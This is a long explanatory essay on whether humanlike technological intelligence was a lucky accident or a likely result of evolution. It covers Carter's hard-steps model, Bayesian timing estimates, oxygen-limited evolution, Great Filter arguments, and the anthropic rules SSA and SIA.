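Fire may have helped supply the brain with energy. Richard Wrangham argues that cooking let our ancestors get more energy from food with a smaller gut. The timing is uncertain, because brains had started to grow well before the oldest secure evidence of fire use, which is about a million years old. Fire was later essential for making pottery and metal. Language let people explain things that were hard to demonstrate, and cumulative culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned.

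Most other clever animals lack something on this list. Dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire underwater. Octopuses have arms, but they live alone and die young. Chimpanzees and South American capuchin monkeys are harder to explain, since they have hands, live for decades in groups on land, and crack nuts with stones.

They seem to lack cumulative culture. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchins and young children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required solving the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the third stage. None of the capuchins did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children solved it within two and a half hours. The children copied and taught each other and shared their rewards, which the other animals rarely or never did.

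Traits such as hands, long lives and language made each other more likely. Better tools, for example, make a long childhood easier to support, and a long childhood leaves more time to learn about tools. If we guessed the odds of each trait separately and multiplied them, the tiny result would therefore exaggerate the luck involved.

Mussini adds that many of the ingredients have evolved repeatedly. High general intelligence seems to have arisen separately in baboons, macaques and apes, and again in South America's capuchins and spider monkeys. He finds that intelligence, complex social life, tool use and culture all appeared within roughly the last 100 million years, and in vertebrates mostly within the last 34 million. He infers that a technological species has become more likely over time, and that humans are probably the first on Earth but unlikely to be the last. The evidence fits a gloomier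 reading equally well. The step from these ingredients to human-like cumulative culture may be the hard one if it has happened only once while the ingredients have come together many times.

### Continents without people

Lineweaver calls the idea that another species would take our place the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes build a society once human civilisation collapses. He argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, separate continents should each have produced it. BBVA OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022) reports that his main example is Australia, which has been isolated for 55 to 100 million years. It produced kangaroos, the platypus and a half-tonne relative of the duck, but no primates and nothing like a human.

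The same test works for other lands that spent a long time apart. The dates here are rough.

| Land | Area today (million km²) | Period of isolation | Some of its cleverest native animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South America | 17.8 | Most of the last 66 million years, ending about 3 million years ago | Capuchin monkeys, parrots |
| Australia | 7.7 | 55 to 100 million years | Cockatoos |
| Madagascar | 0.6 | About 88 million years | Lemurs |
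| New Zealand | 0.3 | About 80 million years | Kea (a mountain parrot) |

None of these isolated landmasses had a technological species until people arrived. South America came closest, but it was not completely isolated, since the ancestors of its monkeys probably floated across from Africa.

Isolation itself doesn't seem to prevent larger brains from evolving. Charuchandra reports in *Image of the Day* that researchers compared 11,554 brains from 1,931 bird species and found that birds on oceanic islands have larger brains than their mainland relatives. An island's size is a more serious problem for the test. Darwin thought evolution was slower on small islands because smaller populations produce fewer useful variations. According to BBVA OpenMind, scientists think Madagascar was too small for large plant-eaters or predators to evolve there.

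A rough calculation shows how much four failures should count. Africa, Europe and Asia cover about 85 million square kilometres and have produced one technological species in the 66 million years since the asteroid. Suppose this rate is typical and the chance of such a species is proportional to land area multiplied by time. For the four isolated lands together, area multiplied by time is about 30% of the total for Africa, Europe and Asia. We would therefore expect them to produce 0.3 technological species, and the chance of none would be e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74%. If technological species evolved at ten times this rate, we would expect three, and the chance of none would fall to about 5%.

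The assumed rate comes from the one region known to have succeeded, so the true rate could be far lower. The arithmetic shows only that the four failures can't rule out the assumed rate. Lineweaver's test is good evidence that technological intelligence does not appear quickly wherever there are animals, but it is weak evidence against Conway Morris, whose view requires such intelligence to appear only once on a whole planet.

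### When evolution repeats itself

Islands may be more useful for working out why evolution repeats itself in some cases and not others. Jonathan Losos has spent much of his career studying the anole lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. On each island, anoles evolved largely independently into several of the same types, including long-legged lizards that live low on tree trunks and short-legged ones that creep along twigs.

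Similar environments often don't produce similar animals. In an extract from his 2017 book *Improbable Destinies*, published by Nautilus, Losos points out that North America has many streams with plenty of crayfish, yet nothing like a platypus evolved there. Hopping rodents evolved separately in deserts around the world, but the kangaroo evolved only once. In New Zealand, which has no native land mammals except bats, the animal that searches the forest floor at night for worms and insects is a bird, the kiwi.

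One reason is that the same problem can have several good solutions. Cheetahs and African wild dogs hunt the same prey, but cheetahs outsprint it and wild dogs wear it out. Another is that a lineage has to start with the body it has. A strong tail might be the best way for a bird to swim, but birds lost their long bony tails over 100 million years ago. A partly regrown tail would only get in the way, and selection can't favour a change that makes an animal worse off now, even if it would be useful later. So penguins swim with their wings and cormorants with their feet.

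The anoles were close relatives living among similar trees, and evolution is most likely to repeat itself under those conditions. Technological intelligence looks less likely to evolve again. An animal that faces a drought might work out where to find water, but it could also migrate, store fat or lie dormant until the rain comes. A slightly larger brain also has to bring enough immediate benefit to make up for the extra energy it uses, long before anyone's descendants invent farming. These obstacles support Gould's side if the replay begins with distant relatives of ours, but they matter less if it begins with apes, which already have fairly large brains.

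### Whether the first species blocks the rest

There might be only one technological species because the first one prevents any others. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving their competitors extinct. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes how strongly selection favours a trait from how many species with that trait a niche can hold. The existence of only one technological species is evidence that there isn't room for many like us, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely the first was.

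Neanderthals are the obvious candidates for a species that we pushed out, though researchers still debate whether we did. They had brains about as large as ours and used fire. But they split from our lineage only about 600,000 years ago, and the common ancestor already had a fairly large brain and made stone tools. If we count them as a second case of human-level intelligence, they are evidence only about what would happen if evolution were replayed from that late point.

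Blocking also can't explain what happened before humans existed. No humanlike species blocked Australia's marsupials for tens of millions of years, or the dinosaurs before them. Lineweaver asks who is supposed to have filled the intelligence niche 500 million years ago. Mills and colleagues mention that an earlier industrial civilisation might have existed and left traces too faint to recognise. Mussini thinks this unlikely, because the fossil record shows little sign of animals with the necessary brains and social lives until fairly recently.

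So humans were probably the first technological species on Earth. But the first such species on any planet will find that nobody came before it, and if it also prevents successors, it will only ever count one. We should therefore expect Gould's count of one whether such species are almost certain to evolve or extremely unlikely. The time the first one took to appear, about 4 billion years on Earth, may be a better clue to how likely they are.

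## The argument from a series of improbable steps

Earth took more than 4 billion years to produce a species that could build a telescope, and it may have only about a billion more before the brightening Sun makes it unfit for complex life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) that this timing is a sign that intelligence is rare, and people who think humans were lucky still rely on his argument.

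Carter compared the time evolution would typically need to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like Earth with the time such a planet stays habitable. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars last a long time because gravity is weak. These causes are unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were similar. Carter therefore assumed that one was much longer than the other.

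If evolution typically needs much less time to produce a civilisation than a planet stays habitable, civilisations should usually appear early, and we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it typically needs much more time, most planets become uninhabitable before a civilisation appears. On the few planets where one does appear, it usually appears fairly late, as ours did, because appearing early would take even more luck. Carter concluded that evolution normally takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

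He gave little space to the possibility that evolution is normally quick but something delayed it on Earth. He found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a long delay. Much of the later disagreement is about whether there was such a reason.

### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution has to get through a series of steps, some of which are hard. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, he compares a hard step to rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy if you have hundreds of throws but hard if you have only a dozen. We can ignore the easy steps, because they will almost certainly happen while the planet is habitable.

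Suppose a hard step happens at a constant rate λ per billion years, so its expected waiting time is 1/λ billion years. The chance that it happens within T billion years is 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>, which is close to λT when λT is small. For example, a step with an expected wait of 50 billion years has, by this approximation, an 11% chance of happening within 5.5 billion years.

Now suppose there are n hard steps. If they could happen in any order, the chance of completing them all would be about λ<sub>1</sub>T × λ<sub>2</sub>T × … × λ<sub>n</sub>T. But evolution has to take them in one particular order. There are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and when the rates are low they are all about equally likely. So the chance of completing the steps in the right order is:

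P ≈ λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × T<sup>n</sup> / n!

If five steps each have an expected wait of 50 billion years, the chance of completing them all in the time available is 0.11<sup>5</sup>/120, or about 1 in 7 million. Doubling that time would make success about 32 times as likely.

The same reasoning shows when the steps should happen on the few planets that succeed. A hard step that happens within the window is about as likely to happen at one moment as at any other, so the dates of the n steps are like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, one before each step and one after the last. The pieces are equally long on average, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after intelligence appears.

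This result does not depend on the rates of the steps. Among planets that completed both, a step with an expected wait of 50 billion years takes the same time on average as one with an expected wait of 50 trillion. The timing is therefore some evidence about how many hard steps there were, but almost none about how hard they were.

This weakens a common argument that life must start easily because it appeared soon after Earth became habitable. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that the origin of life could have been a hard step and still have happened early on any planet that went on to produce observers.

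### How many steps there were

If Earth's habitable window is 5.5 billion years long and 1 billion years are left, we can estimate the number of hard steps, n, by setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1, which gives n = 4.5. This is the time already used divided by the time left, so the estimate depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable.

Carter first assumed that life could continue for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about another 5 billion years. He concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final growth of the human brain. This surprised him, because the fossil record had led him to expect many more. He noted that a shorter future for Earth would allow for more hard steps.

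Later climate models shortened the estimated time left for life on Earth. As the Sun brightens, plants will either run out of carbon dioxide or overheat. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues give complex life another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. The models that Mills and colleagues cite give up to 1.9 billion years. They include work from a 2024 paper in which Graham, Halevy and Abbot argue for a substantially longer future than earlier studies did.

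| Time left (billion years) | Basis for the figure | Best-fitting number of hard steps, if 4.5 billion years have passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | The Sun's steady burning, as Carter assumed | 0.9 |
| 1.9 | Longest estimate that Mills and colleagues give | 2.4 |
| 1.3 | Upper figure from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | A common round figure | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | Lower figure from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 5.6 |

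Published estimates cover a similar range. Watson (2008) thought four steps most likely. Carter's later paper put the number at five, or six if life began on Mars and travelled to Earth.

None of these estimates is precise, because the leftover time should vary a lot among planets that complete all the hard steps. With only one hard step and a window of 5.5 billion years, there is an 18% chance that such a planet has a billion years or less to spare. With twelve hard steps, there is still a 9% chance that it has at least a billion. We therefore can't use the date of our arrival to rule out either one hard step or twelve.

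The dates of earlier steps provide another check, since hard steps should be evenly spaced on average. Mills and colleagues found that the five usual candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this makes the hard-steps model more plausible.

The pattern may be less impressive than it looks. Random points on a line are not usually evenly spaced. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the model predicts that the gaps will have a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion years, but the actual figure is 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so Earth's history is more regular than the model would normally produce. Researchers also already knew the dates when they chose the candidate steps. Carter's six-step list adds the origin of sexual reproduction, and its gaps look fairly even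 too.

The even spacing also depends on the steps being irreversible. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, consider what would happen if catastrophes could reverse them. On successful planets, the next step would then tend to come quickly, before a catastrophe could undo the previous one. Hard steps could therefore happen close together, and counting only widely spaced ones would miss some of them.

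### How improbable the steps might be

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how hard each one was. Lineweaver, in Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, compares their method to giving crows a set of puzzles to find out how hard the puzzles are. But with evolution, we can see only a crow that solved every puzzle before time ran out.

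The researchers dated the start of Earth's habitable period to about 4.2 billion years ago, life to 3.8 billion, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and human intelligence to roughly the present. They took the whole habitable period to be 5.2 billion years. They left out multicellular life because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times and so can't be extremely improbable.

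They then used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. Their prior gave equal probability to every factor of ten in a step's expected waiting time, so a wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion. The shortest wait they allowed was a few minutes, about as long as fast-growing bacteria take to divide. The longest was 10<sup>19</sup> years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe. This prior put about 39% of the probability on waits longer than Earth's whole habitable period.

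To update these probabilities, they calculated how likely the observed dates would be for each set of rates. To correct for the observation selection effect, they then divided by the chance of completing all the steps in time. If a step took a billion years, we can be confident that its expected wait was not just 100 million, because a delay at least ten times the average would happen only about once in 22,000 cases. But the correction means we can't rule out an expected wait of a trillion years. When all the rates are very low, lowering them further reduces the likelihood of the dates and the chance of success by the same factor, so the corrected likelihood levels off at n!/T<sup>n</sup>.

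Taking the dates into account therefore greatly reduced the probability of fast steps, but not of slow ones. The table shows the model's probabilities for two relatively hopeful views about a planet like Earth.

| Steps included | More than a 1% chance of completing the steps: before and after using the dates | More than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance: before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% |
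| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% |

The version with four steps gave an 89% probability that the chance of intelligent life arising was below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 10<sup>24</sup> as a rough count of the stars in the observable universe, so we might well be the only civilisation in it.

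That extreme figure depends heavily on the prior. The dates fit an expected wait of a trillion years and one of 10<sup>19</sup> years equally well, so the probability of the longer wait depends mainly on how much prior probability the researchers gave it. They acknowledge that their upper limit is arbitrary. To get even a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 10% chance of success, they would have had to cap the expected waits at about 40 billion years with three steps, or 16 billion with four, which they consider unreasonably low.

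Their reason is that some steps may need many separate things to come together by chance. Each extra yes-or-no condition halves the chance of the right combination, so a few hundred of them would make the wait astronomically long. A protein chain of 300 units, for example, has more than 10<sup>285</sup> possible shapes. Most proteins now fold into the right shape within seconds, but only because evolution has selected chains that fold reliably, and there was no such selection before life began.

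This is a good reason to include very long waits in the prior when nobody knows how a step happened. A biologist who thinks they know an easy route to complex cells could reasonably use a much narrower prior and get a different answer.

Better fossils might not help much, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even evidence of complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years. Evidence of a second, independent origin, or that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, would be far more informative. Their conclusion assumes that our existence is not in itself evidence that observers are common, which some philosophers dispute.

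### Waiting for the right conditions

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues proposed that there might be no hard steps. They think geologists can easily supply the reason for delay that Carter could not think of. Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans for much of its history, and each may have appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed. In that case, they say, humans evolved "on time", neither early nor late. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model.

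They also need to explain why each step seems to have happened only once. One possibility is that the first lineage to succeed kept others out, as humans may have done. Bacteria evolved two chemically different ways to get energy from light, one based on chlorophyll and the other on a molecule called retinal. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff argue that each works best where the other works badly, so the two can coexist, but both prevent newcomers from evolving a similar system. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably needed air without oxygen to get started, and some organisms later added oxygen to the air.

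Another possibility is that other lineages succeeded but died out without leaving a trace. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared innovations that seem to have happened once with those that happened repeatedly. The apparent one-offs were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old, as we would expect if time had erased the evidence of other cases.

An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily a repeated step could go unnoticed. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because one of their ancestors took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an ancestor of *Paulinella* separately took in a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died a billion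 years ago, we would almost certainly never have found out that it happened twice.

### Complex cells under each account

Complex cells, which make up all animals, plants and fungi, probably began when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, another kind of single-celled organism. Based on the dates above, this happened about 2 billion years after life began.

On the hard-steps account, the merger was extraordinarily lucky. Only complex cells have the complicated machinery needed to swallow other cells, so it is unclear how the bacterium got inside. Once there, it may have shed stretches of DNA that disrupted its host's genes. Complex cells have a nucleus and other defences that limit such damage. The first merged cells would have had to evolve these defences before the damage killed them all, so many mergers may have failed for every one that lasted.

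Mills and colleagues favor the view that most of the 2 billion years passed before there was enough oxygen for the merger. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and complex cells probably needed somewhere between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level. So the merger may have taken only about half a billion years once it became possible. It may also have happened several times, since some puzzling fossils from the period could be the remains of organisms that arose from separate mergers and left no living descendants.

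The timing is consistent with either an easy step or a hard one. Half a billion years is a normal wait for a step that takes that long on average, but it is also what we might see on a lucky planet if the average were a trillion years. The oxygen evidence shows that the date alone is no reason to think the step was hard, but it doesn't show that the step was easy.

Mills and colleagues make similar comparisons for later steps.

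| Step | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air had enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Open fires and fuel-burning industry | About 88% | Probably about the same time |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. It implies that Earth was unsuitable for us for the first 91% of its history. If we count only the 0.4 billion years since then and assume another billion to come, the earlier formula gives n = 0.4, which does not suggest a hard step in that period.

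Animals are a weaker case. By some estimates, the air had enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. One experiment suggests that a small amount of oxygen might have held them back. Clusters of yeast cells grew much larger with no oxygen, or with 72% of today's level, than with 27%. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, could probably bring in more oxygen by driving water past themselves with whip-like tails.

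### Where the oxygen came from

The need for oxygen explains our late arrival without luck only if oxygen was likely to build up. Carter discussed this in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, long before Mills and colleagues. Bacteria produced the oxygen, but Carter followed the palaeontologist William Schopf in suggesting that it built up partly because of later evolution. On this account, sexual reproduction led to more varied life, more dead remains were buried, and the carbon in them could no longer combine with oxygen. If so, the oxygen that animals needed depended on an evolutionary step that may itself have been improbable.

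Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen may have been bound to build up once bacteria began releasing it. Geologists disagree about whether the first large rise took about 100,000 years or hundreds of millions, but either way the rise may have needed only time. In some models, the later rise to modern levels also needs only time.

This leaves the origin of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, which a lack of oxygen can't have delayed. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot. Some chemical evidence points to temperatures above 70°C, close to the limit for the bacteria that release oxygen. Many climate modellers think the water was no warmer than 40°C, in which case a shortage of land and fresh water may have caused the delay. The case against hard steps seems weakest here, because nobody knows which condition was missing, or whether any was.

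Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested whether oxygen could change their result. They modelled two steps: land vertebrates, which could not appear until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence, which could not appear before land vertebrates. Fast steps became much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates that gave intelligence less than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance. This result shows that late oxygen doesn't rule out hard steps, but it is weak evidence that they existed, because the calculation still used the very broad prior.

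### Hanson's reply

Hanson distinguishes four kinds of step in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, his response to Mills and colleagues on Overcoming Bias. An "enable" step has to wait for some condition to change, as the appearance of animals may have had to wait for oxygen. A "delay" step takes a roughly fixed time. A "try-try" step requires a rare solution, which evolution has the same chance of finding in each period. A "try-once" step has only one chance to succeed, such as a planet forming with the right size and composition for life.

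Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with very long expected waits. Hanson accepts that each known step in Earth's history could plausibly have been an enable or delay step instead, and that we don't know enough to rule this out. He also points out that the two accounts can be combined. If there was one hard step, Carter's mathematics still applies to the time left after subtracting the delays.

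His main objection concerns the timing of the major steps. The gaps between them are similar to each other and to how long Earth will remain habitable. Several hard steps would explain this. Otherwise, he thinks it would be "a remarkable coincidence", since past oxygen levels have no obvious connection with when the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable.

This seems too strong. Suppose there were no hard steps and humans were equally likely to arrive at any moment in a 5.5-billion-year window. There would be about a 23% chance that the time left fell between half and twice the average gap of 0.84 billion years. The similarity between the past gaps gives Hanson's case some further support, but researchers had a lot of freedom in choosing which steps to count.

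Hanson also asks why the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations large enough to be visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. He uses the term "Great Filter" for everything that makes dead matter unlikely to become such a civilisation. If none of the steps leading to humans was improbable, some other large obstacle must exist. It could be a try-once step in the past, such as getting the right kind of planet, or it could lie in our future.

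In a note he added on 21 February 2025, Hanson says the published paper makes the second possibility hard to avoid. Mills and colleagues expect that, if there were no hard steps, technology would be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Either something would then have to stop nearly all those civilisations from spreading, or spreading must be impossible. Hanson complains that the paper doesn't discuss this. One of his readers suggested that civilisations may have to avoid disasters such as nuclear war year after year, and that most eventually fail.

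Mills and colleagues say most researchers who look for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but a weaker one for why we see no sign of civilisations that spread through the galaxy, since even slow ships could cross it in about 100 million years, roughly 1% of its age. But we have no examples of a civilisation that spread between stars, so we can't be confident that any would.

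### Looking at other planets

Other planets could provide better evidence than Earth's past, because we can study planets that never produced observers. Mills and colleagues propose surveying the atmospheres of rocky planets with water, active geology and suitable temperatures. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare there. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many of these planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but little oxygen. If neither step is hard, oxygen should be common on the older planets.

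A survey that found plenty of oxygen would count strongly against two of the usual candidates for hard steps, but complex cells, animals and intelligence could still be hard. Astronomers would have to look for signs of technology to test whether technological intelligence is a hard step, which also matters for what might follow human extinction. If they found none, they would have difficulty telling whether civilisations rarely arise or usually don't last.

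Red dwarfs are small stars that can burn for about a trillion years. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success rises with T<sup>n</sup>, so planets around red dwarfs should produce far more civilisations than planets like ours if they are equally suitable for life. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf. Since we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some problem, such as violent flares, makes those planets less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000.

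Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer a different explanation. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that we arrived so early because expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent latecomers from evolving. If astronomers find that red dwarf planets are well suited to complex life, defenders of the hard-steps model will need this explanation or another like it.

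## What our own existence can tell us

Many people who expect intelligence to be common reason from the fact that it evolved on Earth. The biological views differ on how strong this evidence is. One success in one attempt gives some support if Earth is a fair sample of planets with life, but it may be very weak evidence if nobody could ever have observed a failure.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, which evolve on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level brains evolve on almost no planets with life. Under either hypothesis, the members of every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, because of the observation selection effect.

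Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins both have. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence doesn't give us the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

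The same problem affects the lucky details of Earth's history. *Observer selection effects*, a text from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, mentions a moon that keeps the planet stable and a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets.

### Two rules

There are two main rules for reasoning about evidence of this kind. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you think you could have found yourself in, such as humans or the members of all civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. People who accept SIA normally use it together with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination.

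Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, but you can't see your number.

Under SSA, heads and tails are still equally likely, because everyone in either case wakes up in a room. If you then learn that you are in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because all ten people are in rooms 1 to 10 after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails.

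Under SIA, you start by thinking that tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then cancels this advantage, so you end up with a 50% probability for each.

### A hundred planets

Suppose there are 100 planets with life, and all civilisations have the same population. Two theories seem equally likely at first. On the easy theory, each planet has a 1 in 2 chance of producing a civilisation, so we would expect 50 civilisations. On the hard theory, the chance is 1 in 100, so we would expect one.

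Under SSA, with the members of civilisations as the reference class, we learn almost nothing from our existence. Every member would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, whether there were 50 civilisations or one. The probability of the easy theory therefore stays at 50%.

This ignores the possibility that no civilisation arises at all. On the hard theory, the chance of that is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this should count. If there are N planets and each has a chance p of producing observers, they multiply the probability of a theory by the chance that at least one planet succeeds:

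1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

The probability that observers arise somewhere is almost exactly 1 under the easy theory and 0.63 under the hard one, so our existence raises the probability of the easy theory to 61%. With 10,000 planets the effect disappears, because even under the hard theory observers would almost certainly arise on at least one of them. Brewer and colleagues conclude that our existence is evidence only against theories on which observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere.

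Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we multiply each theory's probability by the number of observers we would expect if it were true. The ratio is 50 to 1, so the probability of the easy theory rises to 50/51, or about 98%.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of rule. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies a version of SSA to all conscious minds, including those of animals. If human-level minds were very rare on planets with animals, a randomly chosen conscious mind would almost never be one of them, and our own position would be improbably privileged. Suppose all 100 planets have equal numbers of conscious animals, which greatly outnumber any civilised species. A random mind is then about 50 times as likely to belong to a civilisation if the easy theory is true.

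| Rule | Easy theory favoured by | Probability of the easy theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA, members of civilisations | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Brewer and colleagues' method, members of civilisations | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| SSA, all conscious animals | About 50 to 1 | About 98% |
| SIA | 50 to 1 | 98% |

Brewer and colleagues say that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question being asked, and that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs or ants are conscious. This seems too optimistic for the question of how often animals lead to civilisations, since anyone asking it has to decide whether they could have been one of the animals.

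### Why SIA favours easy evolution

Under SIA, the harder a theory makes the evolution of intelligence, the more our existence counts against it. Suppose we start out 99.9% sure of a theory on which intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, and give the other 0.1% to a theory on which it evolves on half of all planets. SIA favours the second theory by 500,000 to 1, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 99.8%.

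Shulman and Bostrom's own version of Hard Intelligence, in which intelligence evolves on one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, is far less probable under SIA. They say that even if the biological evidence made this version a trillion trillion times as likely as the alternative, someone who accepted SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false. In his slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", because hardly any data could change the result.

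SIA counts only observers who would see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. Our planet is 4.5 billion years old, and if intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet that old. We also see no sign of other civilisations. According to *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), the number of observers in our position is proportional to the rate at which civilisations appear in empty space, multiplied by the share of space that expanding civilisations have not yet filled.

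Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models civilisations whose self-spreading technology makes the places it reaches uninhabitable for observers like us. In this model, technology travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now, even if it had started only about once per million galaxies.

In a model like this, the empty share of space shrinks exponentially as launches of technology that spreads through space become more common. If a fixed fraction of civilisations launch such technology, the number of observers like us is greatest when about 37% (1/e) of space is still empty. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, therefore favours a crowded universe, even though we see no sign of one.

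The universe could contain many observers and still look silent to us if travel between stars is impossible, or if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can spread. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if we initially gave such explanations only a 0.1% chance, SIA would make them more likely than the idea that intelligence is rare. This result is gloomy if the explanation is self-destruction, because that obstacle would lie in our future.

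They also consider whether the empty sky is real. If computers can run conscious simulations of people, there may be far more simulated observers with our experiences than biological ones, and SIA makes it much more likely that we are simulated. A few civilisations could run nearly all the simulations, so more civilisations would not add many observers. Intelligence could then be much rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources for running simulations would go unused.

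### Objections to both rules

Critics of SIA often imagine a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists that they don't need to test two competing theories of the universe. The philosopher is already sure that one theory is true because it predicts far more observers.

Brewer and colleagues make the objection about life in particular. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a prison cell. She starts with no idea how often life arises on suitable planets, and treats each factor of ten as equally likely. She then applies a rule proposed by the statistician Radford Neal, under which she considers how likely it is that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere. This rule often gives the same answers as SIA. Without ever seeing a star, Alice becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

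Even more strangely, if you give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one.

Defenders reply that the reasoning is ordinary. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong argues that if the universe contains no exact copies of you, SIA just means updating on the fact that you exist, as an outsider would on hearing about you. A universe with more people is more likely to include you.

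Whether this is right seems to depend on what the outsider asked. If she asked whether Alice exists and heard "yes", she should favour a crowded universe. If she asked for a description of a randomly chosen inhabitant and got Alice's, she has learned only that the universe is inhabited and some facts about a typical inhabitant. Brewer and colleagues think our position is more like the second case. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for SIA and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

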